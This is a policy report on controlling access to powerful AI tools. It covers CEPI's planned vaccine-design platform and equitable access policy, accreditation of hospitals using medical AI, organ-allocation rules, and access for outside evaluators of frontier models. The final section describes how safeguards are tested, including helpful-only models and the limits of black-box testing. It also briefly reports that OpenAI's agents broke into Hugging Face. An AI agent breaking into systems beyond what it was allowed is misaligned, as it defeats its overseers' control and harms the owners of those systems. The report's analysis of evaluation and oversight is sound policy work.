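The host wouldn't know that the number of harmful users had risen from two to three, since such people hide their activity. It would have to judge the voucher by examining a sample of its files, rather than by waiting for a disaster. If it did catch the third person, it shouldn't cut off everyone the voucher had approved. Doing so would take access away from as many as 1,791 honest researchers because of one bad decision, and other vouchers would start refusing the people they were set up to help.

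## CEPI's pandemic platform and its equitable access policy

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) promised equitable access to its vaccines years before it had an AI tool to restrict. It began work in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic that doctors fought without effective tools, and it funds vaccines against diseases that offer drug companies little profit. It is now planning an AI platform for vaccine research, but the platform could also help someone design a dangerous virus. CEPI has to make restrictions on the platform compatible with its earlier promise, whereas Anthropic restricted its most capable cyber model first and widened access later.

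### The Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI wants the world to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a virus that could cause a pandemic. Its planned platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, would combine AI tools with data from every stage of that work, from virus sequences and outbreak models to clinical trials and regulatory applications. According to Wahome's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, CEPI would first train the platform on hundreds of studies of high-risk viruses, such as the coronaviruses and the families that include Ebola and Lassa. A researcher could ask about a new virus and get proposed vaccine designs within minutes or days instead of months. AI agents would plan and carry out some of the steps themselves.

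This is still mostly an ambition. CEPI estimated that its strategy for 2027 to 2031, which also covers its vaccine programmes, would cost $3.6 billion. By February 2026 it had secured $1.1 billion from backers such as the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Germany, according to Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*.

### The layers of protection

*Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, gives the fullest account of the platform's security. Carter, who co-wrote the NTI framework, advises CEPI on biosecurity, and Olsen leads its work on access to the platform. They describe managed access as the foundation of the platform's security. CEPI would sort data and tools into tiers by how much harm someone could do with them, and would verify users more strictly for the higher tiers.

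The tiers would also protect patients' genomes, clinical records, trade secrets, and data that CEPI receives under licences or international agreements. A single system is simpler for users than a separate application for each kind of data, but it also lets CEPI refuse applicants for reasons other than safety. Suppose a vaccine company that has contributed data objects to a rival using the platform. If CEPI refuses the rival without giving a reason, the rival can't tell whether it failed a safety check or a competitor objected. CEPI could address this by giving the reason for each refusal, and by letting a commercial objection block access only to the objector's own data.

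Users who need the full range of data and tools will have legal agreements and a close relationship with CEPI and its partners. A contract helps CEPI enforce its rules, but existing ties to CEPI would be a poor test of who would use the data and tools safely. Access would stay impartial if any laboratory that met the criteria could sign the contract, including one that had never received a CEPI grant.

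Carter and Olsen also plan a federated data architecture, though they don't describe its design. In a federated system, data stay with their owners, and the platform sends them the analyses to run. A hospital in Sierra Leone with records of Lassa patients, for example, could run an analysis on its own computers and send back only the result, such as how antibody levels relate to survival. To train a model this way, each data owner trains a copy on its own data and sends back the changes to the model's parameters, which the platform combines.

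Federation should make hospitals and governments more willing to contribute, since they don't have to hand over their records, and it avoids creating a single large store that thieves could target. It does less to prevent misuse, because a model that has learned from scattered data what makes a virus more contagious is as dangerous as one that learned it from a single database. Each data owner also needs suitable computers and staff, so the poorest institutions could find it hard to take part without help.

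Cybersecurity would protect the computers and the connections between them. Wahome mentions secure computing infrastructure and controls on data transfers. Anyone who stole the platform's models could run them without the checks on users, so the rest of the scheme depends on cybersecurity.

CEPI also plans to assess the risks of data and models in the system and add guardrails where necessary. It has started working with RAND, an American research organisation, to identify how people could misuse the platform and decide which protections to build first. One proposed protection is a "biosecurity agent", an AI program that would monitor activity and flag suspicious use. A person should review its alerts before anyone loses access, because legitimate researchers will behave most unusually during an outbreak, which is also when wrongly suspending them would do the most damage.

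Most of these layers are still plans. Technical development was only beginning when Carter and Olsen wrote their account, after March 2026, and they expect the details to change. CEPI and Sentinel Bio, an American philanthropy, are writing the rules for access before the platform operates, according to CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine*.

CEPI's controls on its grantees are further along. *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* announced CEPI's first biosecurity policy, which it is applying to new grantees first. In its guidance on assessing projects, CEPI (2026) tells project leaders to consult its biosecurity teams about higher-risk work, and says it can require managed access or an outside evaluation of a grantee's software or data. A university that builds a risky design tool with CEPI's money may therefore have to restrict access to it well before the platform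 opens.

### What the Nairobi workshop asked for

CEPI and the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Africa held a workshop in Nairobi on 3 and 4 March 2026 about the platform and other AI tools for pandemic preparedness. One question was how to give responsible users anywhere in the world the data and tools they needed. Carter and Olsen report that participants wanted decisions about who counts as a trusted user or a legitimate institution to depend on context and follow the principles of equitable access. They also wanted representative, transparent and trusted bodies to oversee those decisions. The account comes from CEPI's side and doesn't record who disagreed or whether anyone proposed specific criteria.

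The demand for context is hard to reconcile with CEPI's aim of setting clear, objective criteria in advance. If officials can adjust the test for each applicant, the criteria mean little, but if they insist on the same documents everywhere, they will favour institutions in countries where those documents are common. CEPI can resolve this by fixing what an applicant has to prove and, as Carter and Butchello suggest, accepting different evidence for it. For instance, every laboratory might have to show that somebody independent reviews its dangerous experiments. A Swiss laboratory could point to its biosafety committee, while a small Kenyan institute could use a committee at a nearby university.

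CEPI should also do as much of this checking as possible before an outbreak. A two-week check is tolerable in an ordinary year, but it would use up a seventh of the 100 days. If CEPI approved institutions in advance and kept their lists of users up to date, it could give them access on the day somebody identified a new virus.

Laboratories approved to use the platform also need enough computing power. CEPI is working with governments and institutions on a network of regional computing centres, which it calls AI factories, so that researchers outside the richest countries can use the platform. Wahome warns that AI could otherwise concentrate vaccine technology in a few countries. *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* extends CEPI's equitable access promise to the AI tools it supports, whether a partner is in Korea, Rwanda or the United States. CEPI has already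 spent several years trying to keep a similar promise about vaccines.

### How the policy binds vaccine developers

CEPI defines equitable access as making vaccines available first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, regardless of their ability to pay. It can't order a drug company to do this, so it writes conditions into its funding contracts. CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) explains the main ones:

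- Grantees publish results in open-access journals and share data.
- They keep a reserve of an experimental vaccine, typically 100,000 to 200,000 doses, for use in trials or an outbreak.
- Increasingly, CEPI caps the price for poorer countries at the cost of production plus a fixed percentage. If a dose cost $2 to make and the contract allowed 20% on top, the most they would pay is $2.40.
- In an outbreak, grantees may have to increase production or transfer their technology to another manufacturer.

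CEPI also tries to obtain a "public health licence", which lets it step in and have a vaccine developed or made if the grantee fails to deliver. Large companies resist these terms. CEPI admits that stepping in can be difficult in practice, for example when it has stopped paying and the company continues alone. Grantees' obligations to the public vary by contract and depend partly on CEPI's bargaining power.

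The Equitable Access Committee of CEPI's board oversees the policy. Under the terms of reference that CEPI (2026) approved in March, the committee has at least four board members and advises on new technologies as well as vaccines. It also publishes summaries of its meetings.

### The fight over the 2018 revision

CEPI's first access policy, from 2017, had stricter written terms. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity with a seat on the interim board, helped write it. The policy contained detailed commitments on prices and intellectual property. It also required CEPI to publish a summary of each contract's terms unless there was an exceptional reason not to and the board approved, as Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* reported.

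In December 2018 CEPI's board replaced its original equitable access policy with a short statement of principles. MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) called the new version "vague, toothless and weak". MSF objected that the policy no longer guaranteed affordable prices and that the detailed guidance for carrying it out would be secret. It blamed pressure from industry for the change. Defenders of the change thought the original policy ignored the business realities that vaccine developers face. By March 2020 CEPI had not rewritten the policy again, but it had set up the board committee to review its funding agreements, and MSF was "cautiously optimistic".

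Public Citizen's *Letter to CEPI* objected that brief summaries of access terms were not enough when most of CEPI's money came from the public. CEPI (2024) replied that its board, committee and investors could see the full agreements on request, and that the investors were satisfied with how it handled contracts and oversight. A health ministry that expects to rely on a vaccine has no such access, so it can't check whether CEPI is bargaining hard enough.

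### The record during COVID-19

CEPI (2022) commissioned an external review of 28 of its COVID-19 agreements from the O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University. The reviewers' main success story was the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine, which CEPI supported early. By November 2021, countries had received two billion doses, about two-thirds of which went to lower-income and lower-middle-income countries. But COVAX, the international programme that CEPI ran with the vaccine alliance Gavi, UNICEF and the World Health Organization, had delivered just over 175 million of them. Most of the doses in poorer countries must have arrived by other routes, so CEPI's contract deserves only part of the credit.

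CEPI got its best access terms from universities and from smaller, newer companies. Larger firms had other funders, including governments that wanted doses for their own citizens. CEPI also paid some developers quickly under initial agreements and left most of the access terms for a second contract. Some people interviewed for the review defended this because a vaccine had to exist before anyone could share it, while others thought CEPI could have demanded modest concessions at the start. All the interviewees came from CEPI's staff or its Equitable Access Committee, which makes this criticism more persuasive and weakens the review's praise for CEPI.

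COVAX shipped nearly two billion doses of various vaccines to 146 countries and territories. CEPI's *Enabling equitable access* cites a model estimating that these doses prevented more than 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022, but concedes that COVAX could not overcome unequal access to vaccines. *Which roads lead to access*, a study of how different COVID-19 vaccines reached the world, concludes that CEPI's access principles had "limited success" because governments made competing deals. It treats the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine as an exception among those CEPI funded.

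MSF's stricter policy therefore probably would not have increased access much during the pandemic. A company with a large order from a rich government could have turned CEPI down. Stricter terms might still have helped with diseases such as Lassa fever, where CEPI has fewer competitors.

### What carries over to a software platform

The contract conditions in CEPI's access policy carry over best to the platform. If CEPI pays a university to build a tool for designing vaccines, it can require the university to offer the tool on the platform at cost and to let someone else maintain it if the team breaks up. The lesson from COVID-19 is to agree on these conditions before paying. CEPI will again have more bargaining power over universities and small companies than over the owner of a leading AI model, which has many other customers.

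The promise to ignore ability to pay also makes sense for a platform, as long as it covers computing as well as admission. CEPI could reserve computing time for outbreaks much as it reserves doses. The priority rule needs more adjustment, because doses should go where the disease is, but the team most likely to design a good vaccine for an outbreak in Nigeria may be in Seoul. Giving that team priority could be best for Nigerian patients but leave Nigerian scientists without the tool. CEPI would therefore need one rule for urgent work during an outbreak and another for building up research in the countries at risk.

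Other parts of the vaccine policy don't carry over to powerful design tools. Vaccine doses don't help anyone design a virus, so CEPI has no reason to vet recipients. Each additional user of such a tool brings some risk of misuse, so a promise to reach everybody in need has to be limited to those who pass a fair check.

The rules on openness may even have to restrict publication rather than require it. Trial results help other vaccine developers, but data on which mutations make a virus more contagious could also help an attacker. Technology transfer can add risk too. Giving a second institution its own copy of a risky model, unlike opening a second vaccine factory, creates another target for thieves, so CEPI could usually offer access to a hosted version instead. CEPI's contracts will have to state which data grantees must share with everyone and which they may share only through the platform,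 or grantees will face contradictory duties.

The policy also offers little help to a user who is refused access. CEPI wrote it to protect whole populations, and the Equitable Access Committee checks whether the organisation is keeping its promises to them. The committee could investigate a pattern of refusals, but its terms of reference don't mention complaints from individual applicants, and it expects to hold only four to six short meetings a year. The committee may also not be representative enough for the participants in Nairobi. The 2022 reviewers recommended that CEPI consider adding a member from a civil society group or another member from a poorer country. The 2026 terms let the board appoint outside experts but don't reserve a seat for either kind of member.

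Carter and Olsen say that CEPI is already developing ways to govern the platform but don't describe an appeals process. CEPI could appoint a small panel, with members from several regions, to hear appeals within days during an outbreak. The panel would have to be independent of the staff who made the original decision and of any company whose data the applicant wanted to use.

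## Hospitals as accredited users of medical AI

Makers of medical AI could rely on the outside bodies that already inspect hospitals and accredit those that meet a standard, whereas CEPI will have to judge for itself which laboratories to trust with its platform. An accreditor could check that a hospital is fit to use AI, and the hospital would then choose the tools, train its staff and watch for mistakes. This resembles the schemes in which research institutions vouch for their biologists, except that an outsider inspects the hospital first.

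Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may work badly on a hospital's patients, and doctors could easily trust it anyway. Few doctors want to misuse such software, so the accreditor has to judge a hospital's competence rather than its intentions.

Parts of this model exist in the United States and the European Union, but neither requires a hospital to have AI accreditation before it buys a tool.

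### Approving the tool and approving the hospital

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, including some AI software. The manufacturer submits evidence that its product works for a stated purpose, and the FDA's decision applies to every hospital in the country. A small hospital benefits from the same review as a teaching hospital, and neither has to repeat it.

Many medical AI tools never go through FDA review. One was a sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and used by hundreds of hospitals. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

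Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026), attribute part of this gap to the FDA's decision to focus its enforcement on AI that works without a physician in the loop. They think the FDA would need a much larger budget to cover everything else. The rules may still change. In October 2026 the American Hospital Association sent the FDA recommendations on regulating devices that use generative AI (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

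Even a good tool can do harm in a hospital where nobody has time to read its alerts. An accreditor can look for such problems, which the FDA can't see from a manufacturer's evidence. But the accreditor doesn't test the tools, so a well-organised hospital can still buy a bad one. Accreditation therefore depends on hospitals being able to tell when a tool is bad themselves.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

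The Joint Commission is a non-profit organisation that has inspected American healthcare providers since 1951. The federal government relies on its accreditation when admitting hospitals to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, so few hospitals can ignore it. In June 2025 the Commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-founded non-profit group that includes technology companies. They planned to write guidance and then base a certification on it (Joint Commission, 2025).

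The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* that September. The guidance has seven elements and covers everything from diagnostic software to billing.

| Element | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Put somebody with technical expertise in charge, and keep the board informed |
| Privacy and transparency | Tell patients when AI directly affects their care, "when appropriate" |
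| Data security | Encrypt patient data and limit what vendors may do with it |
| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors for test results, then keep checking tools in use |
| Safety reporting | Share details of AI-related incidents confidentially with an independent organisation |
| Risk and bias | Find out whether a tool suits the hospital's own patients, using local data |
| Training | Teach staff how to use each tool and what its limits are |

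The sixth element addresses the failure in Michigan. A tool built with data from mostly young, healthy people, for example, could make more errors with older patients. The hospital should ask the vendor which groups it tested the tool on, check for bias before using it, and keep checking afterwards.

The guidance lets hospitals save effort by using their existing safety committees and by checking scheduling software less often than software that influences treatment. Hospitals can also have the vendor do the monitoring, which is cheaper but means the vendor is checking its own product.

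Palmieri and colleagues complain that words such as "appropriate" and "relevant" leave the hard questions unanswered. Doctors don't ask for consent to use a particular scalpel, and it isn't clear whether every X-ray report that involved AI should carry a notice. Palmieri and colleagues think continuous monitoring may be among the most expensive requirements, because the hospital has to track errors and compare results between patient groups over time.

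### The first certified hospitals

The Joint Commission (2026) launched its voluntary AI certification on 1 June. American hospitals and health systems can apply even if another body accredits them. The certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, but it doesn't validate individual products.

A few days earlier, CHAI had published playbooks that turn the guidance into more practical steps. More than 100 healthcare organisations, including community health centres, contributed to them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Applicants therefore have plenty of published guidance on what the inspectors want. The White House offers less to companies hoping to become trusted partners.

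Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn the certificate. It announced the certification on 29 July. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* describes the inspection. The Joint Commission chose which staff to interview and picked tools from the system's inventory. Its surveyor examined how the hospitals had scored each tool's risks and asked how they protected patient data. Hackensack's contracts bar vendors from using the data for their own benefit unless the vendors can show that patients would benefit too.

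The certification process took three weeks, after years of preparation. Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification* reports that BENZAIT, a consultancy, had worked with the certified health system since 2021. The framework they developed requires every proposed tool to have an executive sponsor, a case for its value and a risk assessment covering 12 areas. Before the inspection, BENZAIT also revised the system's procedures and assembled evidence for each standard. BENZAIT sells this kind of help and so has reason to stress how much work it takes, but a rural hospital clearly couldn't produce the same documentation in three weeks.

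Certification is voluntary, so a hospital that fails can keep using its AI tools. A mistaken refusal therefore does little harm, but the certificate does nothing to protect patients at hospitals that never apply.

It is too early to tell whether certified hospitals use AI more safely, but research on ordinary accreditation gives reason for caution. Lam and colleagues compared some 4,400 American hospitals in the BMJ in 2018. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for common conditions than hospitals reviewed by state inspectors instead, but their death rates were no lower. The study suggests that a private accreditor's certificate is a poor guide to how well patients do, though it doesn't show that inspection is useless, since both groups had passed some kind of inspection.

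Accreditors also compete. URAC, another accrediting organisation, has its own AI programme, which *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) calls health care's first AI accreditation. If hospitals can choose between certificates, some will choose the easier one. Medicare's rules limit this problem. The government sets the conditions that a hospital must meet, as a Federal Register notice (2026) on small rural hospitals explains, and a private accreditor's standards must be at least as strict. The government has no equivalent standard for a hospital's use of AI.

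### European hospitals as makers and users

The European Union trusts hospitals with something more ambitious, which is making their own devices. A company normally has to show that a medical device, including diagnostic software, complies with the Medical Device Regulation and give it a CE mark before selling it. Article 5(5) exempts a "health institution" from most of the regulation for devices that it makes and uses itself. The devices still have to meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, as RAPS's *Euro Roundup* notes. The main conditions are:

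- The hospital must make and use the device under a suitable quality management system.
- It must justify in writing why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs as well.
- It can't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It must publish a declaration about the device, document the design, and review how the device performs in use.

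MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) interprets the exemption in detail. A group of national representatives endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding. Software that a hospital writes for its own staff can qualify, and the hospital can deliver it remotely within the same institution, according to the consultancy Enzyme. The law firm PLMJ notes that member states can add their own restrictions.

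Under this rule, the hospital makes its own declaration, and the national authority can ask to see the evidence. This isn't accreditation, since no outside body has to approve the hospital first. The rule suits a university hospital with programmers and a rare group of patients that no company finds profitable to serve. It helps a small hospital nearby much less, since that hospital can't write such software and, if it is a separate legal entity, can't receive a copy.

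In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the rule. The law firm Bristows reports that the proposal would drop the condition about equivalent devices and some of the paperwork, and would remove the ban on supplying devices to other health institutions. But according to the Association for Laboratory Medicine, the proposed wording of the parallel rule for diagnostic tests would allow a transfer only for reasons of public health or patient safety, or in an emergency. Both hospitals would have to keep the device traceable, and the receiving hospital would report incidents to the one that made it.

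This change would help poorer hospitals, as long as meeting the "duly justified" condition doesn't take months of correspondence. The proposal was still before the EU's legislators in May 2026, when the industry association MedTech Europe (2026) urged them to act quickly.

Hospitals will also have duties under the AI Act as "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and ensure that any data it supplies suit the purpose. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, legislators declined to give medical devices a separate regime in the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments they agreed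 in May 2026. But they postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and the later date applies to devices.

The Act's treatment of in-house tools is less clear. AI in a medical device generally becomes high-risk because an outside body has to assess the device, and Article 5(5) removes that requirement. A hospital's own sepsis model might therefore be subject to fewer duties than the same model sold by a company.

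For tools that hospitals buy, the AI Act should suit small hospitals better than the American guidance does. The provider has to do most of the testing before it sells the system, while the deployer mainly has to use it properly and report problems. A hospital with 40 beds can manage those duties more easily than a bias audit.

### How many hospitals test their models

The best evidence on what American hospitals can manage comes from Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*), who analysed answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. The questions covered predictive models, not chatbots. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of deteriorating or missing an appointment.

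Sixty-five percent of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of these got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning whether they worked equally well for different groups.

Hospitals need to test medical AI for more than accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) mentions a widely used algorithm that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. It predicted patients' future medical costs and used these as a measure of need, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. A hospital could have confirmed that the cost predictions were accurate without discovering this bias.

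Testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Nong said a "growing digital divide" could threaten patient safety, Healthcare Dive reported. She also pointed out that many better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. The survey can't show that money causes hospitals to test, since a large system might also have better managers or more statisticians. Hospitals also reported their own testing and may have defined it generously.

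A later brief from the federal health technology office, ASTP (2025), reported that 71% of hospitals used these models in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Use was lower at small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals, and at critical access hospitals, which are mostly small rural hospitals that get special Medicare payments. Most hospitals that used models had tested some of them for accuracy and bias, but fewer had tested most or all. The headline figures may therefore overstate how thoroughly hospitals test, since they can include a hospital that has tested only two of its ten models.

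### The problem with a strict standard

Palmieri and colleagues report that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many are rural and have little money to spare. A small hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. Joint Commission leaders say they designed the certification for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics, according to Emily Olsen's *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (2026). But a small hospital has too few patients for some tests, however well organised it is.

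Suppose a hospital treats 30 patients with sepsis in a year and its model catches 24 of them, or 80%. With so few patients, the model's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. If six of the patients are Black and the model catches four of them, the plausible range for Black patients is about 30% to 90%, so the hospital can't tell whether the model misses sepsis more often in them.

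If 20 such hospitals pooled their results, they would have 600 patients, 120 of them Black. If the proportions stayed the same, the model would catch 67% of the Black patients (plausible range about 58% to 74%) and 83% of the others. Together, the hospitals would have found a serious problem that none of them could have found alone, even with a much bigger budget.

A standard that requires every hospital to test for bias protects patients at large hospitals but may deny AI tools to patients elsewhere. For now, a hospital that fails to meet the standard faces limited consequences. By the end of 2025 the Joint Commission had not made its guidance a condition of ordinary accreditation, although Palmieri and colleagues expected courts to consult it when deciding whether a hospital had been negligent. They thought judges might make allowances for a hospital's limited resources. If the standard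 became a condition of accreditation, a rural hospital that couldn't meet it would give up its AI tools rather than risk its Medicare payments.

If a small hospital lost access to a tool, the effect on its patients would depend on how good the tool was. Losing a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases may do them no harm, and could even help if nurses stopped wasting time on false alarms. Losing a good model could lead to deaths, especially in a hospital with no specialist on duty at night. Nobody knows which kind a hospital has without a test, so simply exempting small hospitals from testing would be a mistake, and somebody else has to do it for them.

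### Sharing the work

Palmieri and colleagues compare testing AI tools to licensing doctors. A hospital doesn't examine every new doctor's medical knowledge from scratch, because a state agency has already done so. They would like an authority to do much of the AI testing once for everyone, but no such agency exists.

CHAI proposed a network of private "assurance laboratories" that would test algorithms so that hospitals could rely on the results. The Biden administration favoured the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics worry that a coalition with so much industry involvement would protect the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. The worry is reasonable because a start-up might have to pay a laboratory that its competitors helped to design. A public body could run the tests instead, or the laboratories could publish their methods and test any vendor's algorithms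 at a fixed price.

Central testing can miss local problems. A hospital might record blood tests in an unusual format that causes the model to make errors, and an average pooled across hospitals would hide this. The check for local faults can be much simpler than a full evaluation. A nurse and a doctor could review 20 alerts a month and call the vendor if most of them made no sense.

Support networks would help with the rest. Nong and colleagues call for technical support, tools and educational resources so that all hospitals can use models safely. CHAI's playbooks provide some of this material, but hospitals still need staff to carry them out. An independent hospital could instead share an AI committee with its neighbours or use a large health system's committee. Hospitals within health systems have a higher rate of testing, which is some evidence, though not proof, that this might work.

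There is also a case for varying the standard with the tool's risk, but not with the hospital's wealth. The Joint Commission's guidance already matches monitoring to risk. A hospital with few resources could use scheduling software after a light check, but could use a sepsis model only if an outside laboratory had tested it. If the standard varied with wealth, a poor hospital could use the same sepsis model with less testing, and its patients would bear the extra risk.

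Public money has worked for a related purpose, the adoption of electronic health records. From 2009 the federal government paid hospitals to adopt them and funded regional centres to help small providers. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from under 10% in 2008 to more than 80% in 2015. Some hospitals would have adopted records anyway, but types of hospital that didn't qualify for the payments, such as psychiatric hospitals, made much slower progress. Most hospitals now get their predictive models through these record systems. But monitoring a system for years is harder than buying one, so a single grant would do less for AI testing than a permanent regional service.

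### Products for verified clinicians

Some developers verify individual health professionals rather than hospitals. OpenEvidence, an American company whose chatbot uses published research to answer medical questions, grew by making the chatbot free for verified health professionals in the United States, and earns money from advertising. Doximity, an online network for American doctors, also offers AI tools to its verified members.

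Companies can verify American clinicians with the National Provider Identifier, a number that the government gives to health professionals. Anyone can look up these numbers in a public register, so the company also has to confirm that the number belongs to the person using it. A licence matters for safety because a doctor is better placed than most patients to notice a wrong dose. But these companies also have a commercial motive to verify clinicians, since drug makers pay more to advertise to doctors than to the general public.

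This approach puts poor hospitals at less of a disadvantage, because a doctor working alone in Montana can sign up as easily as a professor at Harvard. But it can exclude foreign doctors for a reason unrelated to risk. A well-trained doctor in Ghana has no American identifier, so she can't use a product that accepts nothing else. The developer could accept other countries' medical registers, though it would have to learn how reliable each one was.

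Verifying the doctor also leaves nobody to monitor the results. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,342 physicians, 81% used AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. Some of that use will be on doctors' own phones, so even a certified hospital with an excellent inventory of the tools it bought may not know what its doctors ask chatbots.

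### Organ transplants as a comparison

The American organ transplant system has had decades to work out how to qualify institutions while treating patients fairly. It separates vetting institutions from allocating organs more clearly than any of the AI programmes does. The comparison is limited because, unlike with kidneys, one hospital's use of an AI program doesn't leave less for others.

To perform transplants, a hospital must meet Medicare's conditions and belong to the national transplant network, which checks that it has suitable surgeons and facilities. The hospital's doctors then decide which patients to put on the waiting list. When an organ becomes available, a computer ranks the patients by a published rule. For kidneys, the factors include waiting time, tissue match, distance and how long the patient is likely to benefit. The network asks for public comments before it changes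 the rule, and the public can look up each hospital's results.

A published rule can still be unfair. For years, many hospitals used a formula for kidney function whose adjustment for Black patients made their kidneys appear healthier than they were. Patients usually start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their kidney function falls below a threshold or they begin dialysis, so many Black patients started late. The network banned the adjustment in 2022 and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit for additional waiting time, averaging about two years. Because the formula was public, critics could identify the fault and the network could calculate how much waiting time each patient had lost. The White House's partner lists are secret, so people whom officials leave off them have no way to identify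 a fault in the selection or work out what they lost.

Before adding a patient to the transplant list, hospitals consider whether the patient can pay for anti-rejection drugs and has help at home, so poorer patients are less likely to be listed. Richer patients can register at several hospitals and travel to whichever has an organ first. Steve Jobs, who lived in California, received a liver in Tennessee in 2009. The ranking rule treats everyone on the list alike, but patients who never reach the list are left out, like the clinic that can't afford a security audit.

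People running the system can also depart from the rule. The New York Times reported in 2025 that officials had skipped patients on the list for nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors the year before, several times the rate of a few years earlier. They are allowed to do this when an organ might otherwise go to waste, but the exception had become routine. A Houston hospital halted its liver and kidney transplants in 2024 after finding that a doctor had improperly changed the criteria for accepting donors, which could prevent patients from getting offers. The patients couldn't have known, because they couldn't see the criteria entered for them.

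When regulators judged hospitals by how many patients survived after a transplant, some hospitals became reluctant to accept sicker patients or less perfect organs. An accreditor that judged hospitals by the number of AI incidents they reported would likewise discourage them from reporting. The Joint Commission's guidance partly avoids this by having hospitals report incidents confidentially to an independent organisation, but patients can't use confidential reports to decide which hospital to trust.

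## Access for outside evaluators and researchers

The companies that build the most capable AI models also run most of the safety tests on them, so the public depends on these companies for information about the models' safety. Outside evaluators could check the results, but they need access to the model, and the developer usually decides whether to grant it.

### Why examiners need more than customers get

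A customer gets the finished product with its safeguards on. If the model refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, the customer can't tell whether it is unable to or its safeguards blocked the answer. An evaluator has to find out which, because safeguards sometimes fail. The developer can help by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones.

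Evaluators also need time with a model before its release, while the developer can still change its plans, and they need permission to attack it. An outsider who attacks a model without permission may lose their account or face legal action. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers wanted a legal "safe harbor" to protect such testing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained there that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

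Inviting an outsider only partly solves this problem if the developer picks the outsider. An evaluator that embarrasses the company may not be invited back, and without access it has no work. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, acknowledged this pressure after investigating how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that their wish not to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

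### Three levels of access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning, but can't see its internal workings. Grey-box access gives a limited view of those workings. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine them, including the model's activations (the numbers it computes while handling a request) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter its output), and can retrain the model towards any objective.

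*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these with information and time, which evaluators also need, to define three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, versions saved during training, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards; at least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
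| AL2, grey-box | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, probabilities behind each word, responses of the safety filters | How the developer ran its own tests; at least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients, retraining towards any objective, the safety filters themselves | Full internal test reports, contents of the training data; more than 20 business days | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

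At AL1, an evaluator will probably find only the obvious problems. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the result depends on how well the evaluator chooses them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, although a million such requests from the public would produce about 100. The security risk is fairly low, but a malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

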